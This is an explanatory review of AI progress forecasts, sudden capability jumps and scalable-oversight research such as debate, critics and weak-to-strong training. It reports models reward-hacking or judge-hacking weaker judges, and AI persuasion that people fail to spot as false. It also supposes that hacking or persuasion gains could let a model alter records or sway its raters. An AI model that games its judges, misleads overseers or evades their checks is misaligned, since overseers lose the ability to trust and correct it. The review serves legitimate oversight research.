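*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and a takeoff following within a couple of years. In August 2026 the project's forecasters thought the world was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. They forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. These dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically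 can.

A simplified version of their method shows how it produces such a date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast as they would be without it, an uplift of 2. He thought the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubled every five months. He estimated the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

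On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made their forecast dates much earlier. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. This is roughly the result if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, their model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026 at less than 4%. They estimate that the AI-driven speed-up is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

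All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The group also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Several methods lie behind the new dates:

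| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff-reported speed-ups exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's toy model, assuming that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
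| The group's older model, keeping only runs that match 1.7 times today | February 2027 |

The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Most of the inputs come from one company, and several of the methods use METR's estimate or the staff reports that METR considered weak. The last row also assumes that the measurement is correct. Under the model, the measured outcome had less than a 4% chance, so either the model was badly wrong or the measurement is off, and the February date follows only if the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what their model had got wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the model to match an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, its dates moved later, because its typical run implied faster growth than that.

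The group says it published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modelling errors, though it doubts that these errors would overturn the main conclusions. METR's report was the largest single influence on the new forecasts, so the forecasts add little support for the report.

### Reasons to doubt a runaway loop

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from how it is measured. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the report, puts the speedup at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. For example, a gain of 19 index points in the past year would be 1.9 times an earlier pace of 10 points a year, but only 1.4 times a pace of 13.5. METR also warns that Anthropic's early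 growth may have been unusually slow and that AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. It also lists reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

Public evidence for a new acceleration was weak before METR's report. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd looked at the length of programming and research tasks that models can complete, and found Claude Opus 4.6 only slightly above the existing trend at a 50% success rate and about on it at 80%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was already convinced that progress was speeding up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. But Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up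 from 1.7 times, the figure in the company's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9 times.

AI progress has also sped up before for reasons largely unrelated to a feedback loop. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration around the time developers turned to reasoning models and used more reinforcement learning in training. One of its four measures, which gives a model no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. A new training method can raise scores on most benchmarks for a year or two and then stop producing gains. METR believes non-AI causes mattered in late 2025, so something similar could have happened at Anthropic.

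Even if AI is responsible for the whole speed-up, the speed-up may not last. In a July 2026 METR note on the economics of the loop, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham distinguish how much AI may accelerate AI research from whether the feedback is strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Suppose a company whose research input doubles every year gives all its staff an assistant that immediately doubles their output but never improves again. Software progress doubles in speed at first. But the researchers also use up ideas faster, so the pace falls to 1.3 times the old one after a year and 1.14 times after two. The average over the first year is about 1.6, which is inside METR's interval. One year of faster progress therefore can't show that r is high enough for an explosion.

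Anthropic's assistants have kept improving, and staff polls, which may not be reliable, suggest that the gains were still growing in October. In the same example, AI's contribution to research input would have to keep doubling every year to hold the pace at double, and grow faster than that to increase the pace further. Whether it can grow that fast depends on how much experiments and chips limit it, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of those limits.

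## Sudden jumps in single abilities

A single ability can go from useless to reliable within one correction cycle, even if overall AI progress never speeds up. An overseer who tracked only the average would see nothing unusual over those few months, even though the gap between AI systems and their overseers had opened abruptly in one field.

### How steady improvement turns into a jump

Many useful tasks are long chains of steps in which one mistake spoils the whole. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes on different steps are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability

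success = p^n

A system that must complete 30 steps in a row succeeds about 4% of the time if it is 90% reliable at each step, and about 74% of the time if it is 99% reliable. A small improvement at each step can therefore take the system from nearly always failing the whole task to usually succeeding.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
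| 90% | 59% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 90% of the time has even odds of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99%, it has even odds on a task of about 69 steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold lets it handle tasks about ten times as long.

In real tasks, however, mistakes cluster and a system can undo some of them. Suppose an AI agent gets 10% of its steps wrong but learns to catch and repair nine in ten of its mistakes. Its effective reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its success on the 30-step task rises from 4% to 74%, although its first attempts are no better. An overseer who tested it on single steps, with no chance to try again, would see no change.

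Todd writes that many people expect something like this on long programming tasks. They think that once AI learns the planning and error correction needed for a task of several weeks, it should manage tasks of several months too. One of his readers objected that a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily plan a project lasting years. If that's right, long tasks require different skills as well as fewer mistakes, and the formula overestimates how well AI will do on them.

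### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether jumps like this are real. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collected dozens of cases in which models scored no better than chance until they passed a certain size, then did much better. GPT-3 models could barely do three-digit addition and similar sums until training used about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations (FLOPs). Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23, so the threshold depended on the model family as well as the ability.

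Experts can misjudge why a model fails at a task when the ability appears only above a certain scale. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later passed the test without the major design changes they had proposed.

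*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. The paper explains them with the formula above, using tokens (the fragments of text a model writes) in place of steps. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, smooth improvement on each digit looks like a sudden ability to add. The paper admits that errors on different tokens aren't independent, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.

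"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models adding four-digit numbers. Scoring the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, instead of all-or-nothing, turned the jump into a smooth improvement. The paper also used many more questions, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred, and found that even the small models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

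Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. They had found that small models became steadily better at predicting the right answer while their accuracy stayed at chance. But many jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer that one mistake can spoil, and they couldn't predict from the smooth measure when accuracy would start to rise.

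Later critics questioned the smooth measures. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's stated probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares two models that ignore the question. With four options, a model that always puts all its confidence on option A scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, though neither model does better than chance. A smooth curve may therefore reflect a model becoming less overconfident long before it learns the task.

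That paper, as quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), argues that an ability appears when the model's prediction error in training falls to a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains under continuous scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, likewise finds that jumps remain on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. The metric explanation seems right for long exact answers, such as sums, but unproven in general.

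Even when a jump in scores comes from all-or-nothing scoring, the real-world effects can jump too. An attack on a computer network may do little damage if it fails at step 29 but a great deal if it finishes. The scoring argument is good news mainly because it suggests that some underlying ability is improving smoothly, and an overseer who identifies that ability can anticipate the jump.

### Predicting a jump before it happens

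Researchers have since looked for such early signs. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that were still guessing on a test and gave them extra training on that kind of question. Improvement then began in weaker models, and the more examples the researchers used, the weaker the model at which it began. By repeating this with less and less data, they could estimate how capable a model would have to be to improve without any extra training. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times the training compute of those they had tested, which would give a year's notice if a developer quadruples its training compute every year.

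Two of the four tests were also scored with a continuous measure, and the jump still appeared, which counts against the claim that better scoring always removes it.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, looked much further ahead by making the test easier. They gave models part of a worked solution, for example with half the words blanked out, and varied how much they revealed. Models that scored almost nothing on the original questions scored above zero with hints, and accuracy rose smoothly with both the size of the hint and the size of the model. In its simplest form, their law is

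accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Because help and compute are added inside the curve, a small model's performance with a lot of help is evidence of how a large model will do with none. The researchers fit the law to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero to predict how larger models will do on the original test.

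The method used only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs to predict how a model with a thousand times as much compute would score on a set of school maths problems. The larger model scored 25.9%, and the prediction was within 3 percentage points. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests in the main comparison, the method cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

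This is a substantial advance on 2022, when these abilities looked unpredictable almost by definition. But the method needs an existing test, and usually a correct solution to take hints from. An overseer can't run it on an ability that nobody has thought of, and a task like writing a thirty-year pension plan has no correct solution to draw on. The small and large models also come from the same family and differ mainly in size.

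Changes in training method are a problem for every forecast of this kind. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of training compute. They fitted curves to earlier models and checked them on later ones, and the curves stayed accurate on four of six tests. In mathematical reasoning, the best attainable score kept rising because developers got more out of the same compute.

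People can also bring out a new ability after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Even after careful testing, a developer could have concluded that such a model was bad at arithmetic, only for a user to find a prompt that made it much better. According to the report, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

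### Jumps in the history of technology

Google DeepMind's safety plan cites a search for historical jumps by the research group AI Impacts, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The investigation measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departed from it.

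The researchers examined 38 trends and found large, robust jumps in 12 of them. Ten developments caused these jumps, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. Neither of the two AI cases they examined had a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. The first was the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The second was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, which stayed close to the earlier trend, although that trend was based on only two years of results.

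The results depended on what the researchers measured, as they did with language models. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was far faster than a ship for short messages but slower for anything over about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but there was no clear jump in destruction per dollar.

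Grace also describes how gradual progress can cause a sudden jump when it has no effect until it passes a threshold. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. The Wright brothers' first plane was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. The first plane to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the ships. Intercontinental missiles were a similar case, since a missile that coasts most of the way has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace thinks someone watching both trends could have predicted that jump.

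Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over this kind of history in 2021, in a series of conversations with other alignment researchers. Christiano concluded from it that new technology generally takes a lot of work and that bigger rewards attract more people to do it, so a competitive field should have few large shortcuts left for one team to find. Yudkowsky thought the path to advanced AI probably did contain such shortcuts, so a team that found the right idea might get far ahead of everyone else. He argued that large gains often go untaken, and gave the Bank of Japan's monetary policy as an example.

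His colleague Rob Bensinger doubted that base rates were much use. He said that to predict the effect of the first atom bomb, one should study its physics and spend little time on steam engines. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that nuclear weapons rested on entirely new physics and that he saw nothing comparable in AI.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to estimate how often technologies see big jumps, using a sample that wasn't selected for them. He judged that 12 of 50 technologies had seen one, and guessed that about four of those would be confirmed by closer study. Shah thought the right prior for a jump in AI might be as low as 5%, partly because people had already worked on AI for sixty years, and partly because a jump around human level is a narrower claim than a jump at some point in AI's development.

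Most of that debate was about AI as a whole, and there the historical evidence seems to favor Christiano. The evidence is less reassuring about single abilities. A base rate of four in 50 is low for one trend, but at that rate an overseer watching a hundred separate abilities should expect about eight of them to jump at some point. Technologies also had centuries to jump, so the rate is of little use for predicting a jump in any particular year.

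### Steps and bends in the recent record

The Epoch Capabilities Index reflects changes in general progress but barely moves when a single ability jumps. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by 16.5 points in the first 21 months and by 24.7 in the next 21, so the pace increased by half. Three scores are too few to show whether progress jumped once or settled into a faster rate.

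In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to tell these apart using four measures: its index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and another based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the earlier results and compared their predictions with the later ones, mainly over the following six months. The eight were a straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning models and all others, and five curves that bend upwards, the most extreme of which reaches infinity on a definite date.

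Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the first three measures. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several upward-bending curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because developers have not focused their training on such tasks, but Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared.

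The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can often check the answer. Automatic checking lets developers train AI systems intensively on these tasks, and it also makes the results easy for overseers to judge. Some of the fastest gains in ability have therefore come where overseers can most easily keep up. Abilities that are hard to check may have improved more slowly, but if they improved at least as fast, overseers would be slow to find out.

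Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, looks sudden on a percentage scale but seems to have been very fast, fairly steady growth. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September on the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model plays. If we treat the scores as success rates, the odds of success roughly tripled every month from March to July, then almost quadrupled in the next six weeks, which is a slightly slower pace. Three scores from two companies are thin evidence for a growth rate, though.

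Here too, the result depends on how ability is measured. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% using a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. An overseer who tested the model in one setup could badly underestimate what it would do in another.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected the problems and cut the set from 50 to 43. The corrections can't plausibly explain most of the rise, but two scores fourteen months apart can't show whether performance jumped suddenly or began to improve faster.

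Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the most disputed case. Todd reports that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months' progress in two months. His best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's version gives more weight to programming and to tasks that a model carries out by itself. A reader pointed out that the two results aren't independent, because the outside estimates are Anthropic's scores converted to Epoch's scale.

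Even on Anthropic's own figures, the size of the acceleration depends on where the new trend begins. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before if the trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times as fast if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, though one unusually good model can produce either figure.

Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, a general skill at long tasks that would keep producing gains, and researchers whom AI had made more productive. He found the first two the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times the size. A company can't make an increase like that every two months, so Mythos would be a one-time jump. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. METR's later report on Anthropic makes a lasting acceleration more likely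 at that company, though the evidence for the whole industry is weaker.

Neither reading shows what happened to any single ability. A model can be on a general trend and still be far better than its predecessor at breaking into computers. Todd, who took the on-trend estimate seriously, also described the model's hacking abilities as dramatic. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI was ahead of its earlier trend on cyber tasks.

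### When the gap opens in one field

A general score gives an overseer little warning of a sudden jump in one ability. If an index were a plain average of 37 tests and one went from 4% to 74%, the average would rise by less than two points. The overseer needs a separate measure for each ability that could do serious harm, preferably one that records partial progress, such as how many steps of a simulated attack the model completes before it fails.

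A gap in one field is easier to deal with than a gap in every field. The developer can withhold the tools the ability requires, bring in specialists, or limit who may use the model for that kind of work, and carry on as usual in other fields. DeepMind's plan relies on this when it allows for occasional surprises.

A sudden jump in some abilities could widen the gap between a model and its overseers even in fields where the model's own skill had not changed, because overseers depend on things those abilities affect. Becoming much better at chemistry would not affect the records of a model's other work, but becoming much better at hacking might allow it to alter them, and becoming much better at persuasion might allow it to win over the people who rate its answers.

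Weakness in one ability can also limit the effect of another. A model may be excellent at finding security flaws but do little damage because it loses track of long tasks. If a later version can work for days, years of progress at finding flaws may take effect at once, even though both abilities improved gradually. An overseer could anticipate some of these cases by asking what limits each ability that is improving quickly but still looks harmless, and how soon that limit will disappear.

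## How well a weaker judge can supervise a stronger system

An overseer who notices that a system's ability is growing fast still has to judge the work it produces, and that work will eventually become too hard for them to judge. AI help can let them judge harder work. In recent experiments, it made many weaker judges better and some worse. If the help doesn't improve as the systems do, it only delays the point at which overseers can no longer tell good work from bad.

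### Four ways to help a judge

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a long program calculates income tax correctly, and can't follow most of the code.

The simplest help for the judge is a critique. Suppose a second model reads the program and reports that it taxes people twice if they have two pensions. The judge can check this by entering such a person and looking at the result, without understanding the rest of the program.

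In a debate, two models of about equal ability defend opposing answers over several rounds, and the judge picks a winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that models trained to win debates would learn to be truthful. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from only one model and can question it about the answer it defends (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

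An overseer can also break a task into parts that are easier to check. For tax software, one reviewer could compare the tax tables with the law, another could test the rounding, and a third could check how the parts pass numbers to each other. In a version called iterated amplification, developers combine answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. The approach depends on dividing the task well, because a program can be wrong even when each part works as described.

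The last method is for developers to train the stronger model on many examples labelled by the weaker supervisor, including some labelled wrongly. If the stronger model already knows a lot about tax, the labels may mainly show it what people want, and it may not copy all of the supervisor's mistakes. When a model does better than the supervisor whose labels it learned from, this is called weak-to-strong generalisation. But the training doesn't make the supervisor a better judge, so it needs some other way to find out whether the model has done better.

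### How researchers measure the help

Testing these methods is difficult because someone has to know the right answers, and the methods are meant for work that nobody can judge. Researchers get around this with an experiment called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that the non-experts can't do the task or oversee the model unaided, so they supervise it using the method under test. The researchers then compare the result with what the model achieves under expert supervision. Many experiments replace the non-experts with a weaker AI model and the experts with an answer key.

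A common way to report the result is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained with weak supervision, and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60% of the gap.

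Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a similar measure for debate. They trained a Google DeepMind model on hard mathematics problems, with a smaller model judging its solutions without an answer key. When the judge worked alone, it approved more and more solutions, but the share that were correct peaked and then fell, because the model was learning to win approval rather than to do mathematics. In the debate version, the model also acted as a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer, and the solutions stayed near their best level.

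At its peak, the model solved 72.63% of the test problems when trained without a critic, 74.74% with one, and 77.30% when trained on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues therefore report that debate recovered 45% of the gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

This calculation uses the model trained without debate as its lower reference point. The standard formula uses the judge's own score of 66.70% instead, which means training without a critic recovers 56% of the gap and debate recovers 76%. Figures for the gap recovered are comparable only if they use the same lower reference point, and here both calculations describe the same improvement of two percentage points. The steadiness probably matters more than the two points, because on a task without an answer key, developers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and so couldn't stop training there.

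*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 study by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. Training on the labels alone left GPT-4 well short of its full ability. When the researchers changed the training so that GPT-4 could hold on to its own confident answers, it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Later refinements have brought smaller gains. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a very small model to label examples for models 14 and 28 times its size. Taking into account the small model's confidence in each label raised the larger models' average score from 55.8% to 56.6%. Another AI model did the scoring, so it is hard to say whether people would notice the difference.

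### When a critic or a debate helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The last column shows how much better the judge separated right answers from wrong ones with the critic than with the proposer alone.

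| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the judge's prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programs) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
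| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programs) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The judge benefited when the critic was better than the judge at recognising a correct answer and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge. Judges also did less of their own checking once they had a critic. With gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Where debate helped, a single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds changed few verdicts.

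Five pairs is a small sample, and both puzzle pairs gained, so the type of task may matter as much as the critic. The explanation does fit older results, though. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. When the judges were weaker models, they got 76% right, up from 48% without help, and human judges got 88%, up from 60%. Some of that benefit came from the debaters quoting the story. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind also tried debate on mathematics, programming and logic. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

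The most recent evidence on human judges is encouraging but modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in turns of at most 100 words. People who read a debate chose the correct statement out of two 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy didn't improve with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

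Random guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, so much of the improvement came from correcting that belief. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting people discuss the debate among themselves brought no improvement.

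AI judges did less well in the same study. When the researchers did not alter the judges' beliefs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (which could be due to chance), and the small Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who replaces human judges with cheap AI ones may therefore lose the benefit of debate.

The way an assistant presents its help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave human fact-checkers an AI assistant. It made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them search results and evidence led to better-placed trust. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In most jobs that would be a reason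 to leave the work to whichever is better, but an overseer can't do this when the AI system's reliability is in question.

Most of this is still laboratory work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### What happens as the gap widens

Whether help keeps the gap small depends on how it scales. Call the system's advantage over an unaided judge its lead. If help adds a fixed amount to the judge's ability, the judge falls behind again as soon as the lead has grown by that amount. If it closes a fixed share s of the lead, the gap that remains is

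gap with help = (1 − s) × lead

The two kinds of help can look identical in one experiment and come apart later:

| Lead over the unaided judge | Gap if help adds 8 points | Gap if help closes 80% of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 12 | 4 |
| 40 | 32 | 8 |

Even help that closes 80% of the stronger system's lead over its judge only slows the growth of the remaining gap. If the lead grows by 7 points in a six-month correction cycle, the gap grows by 1.4. To hold the gap at 2 points while the lead goes from 10 to 40, the share of the lead that the help closes has to rise from 80% to 95%.

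To show which row of arithmetic applies, an experiment would have to follow one method across a long series of increasingly strong systems. Existing experiments give only partial answers. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, and the model then learned to mislead the judge sooner. Adding a round in which the model answered its critic brought the accuracy of the solutions nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique. However, the weak judge still deteriorated about as fast as the normal one had, and from a lower starting point.

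Weaker judges may also need a different kind of help than stronger ones. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but made two stronger judges' results slightly worse. These results come from one pair of models. With a second pair, the method's effect did not clearly depend on the judge's ability.

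Training on weak labels seems to work less well as the gap between supervisor and student widens. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a model with seven billion parameters improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with one of 1.5 billion. It also found that larger students make better use of weak labels, which partly offsets this effect.

In the debate results of Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, Gemini 3 Flash, the judge furthest behind at solving the puzzles, gained 14 points. A judge can still succeed against a much stronger system, because that system can also supply a more capable critic. Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. The share s rises only if the critics improve faster than the answers get harder to fault. Joshua Engels and colleagues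 (2025) modelled oversight across capability gaps and found that it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

The size of a judge's advantage over the system may also be a poor guide to how well it can supervise. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics, using AI judges that were mostly as large as the models or larger. As training went on, the judges accepted more answers while the models' accuracy stayed flat or fell. In one accepted solution, every step was right except the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up less deeply fooled. In one comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a better judge with a smaller advantage. Wang acknowledges that twelve combinations of tiny models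 are too few to separate the effect of a judge's quality from that of its advantage. The results do show that training can exploit a judge's blind spots well before the system becomes stronger than the judge.

### Errors that models share

A critic is useful only if it catches flaws that the judge would miss. Suppose each of them misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of flaws get past both. If they make the same mistakes, 10% do, so the critic adds nothing. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%.

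In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, and that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves. If mistakes keep becoming more similar, each AI reviewer an overseer adds could help less than the one before.

One remedy is to choose reviewers that differ, and Carro and colleagues found some evidence that this helps. They gave AI judges true or false beliefs about a topic, showed them a debate, and let them discuss it in panels of seven. Among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion left accuracy at about 50%. In panels drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges in a correct minority abandoned the right answer 16.5% of the time among copies of themselves and 11.1% of the time in mixed panels.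 Judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time among copies and 27.8% of the time in mixed panels.

The mixed panels also had varied personas, so differences between the models may not fully explain their results. If Goel and colleagues are right about the trend, panels of different models will become less diverse than they appear.

### Persuasion that outruns judgement

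A judge who can't check a claim has to go by how convincing it sounds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far people changed their views on British policy questions after a conversation of about 14 minutes. AI systems moved them 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had three weeks' notice. In another experiment, an AI system raised more than three times as much extra money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

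Most important for oversight, people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

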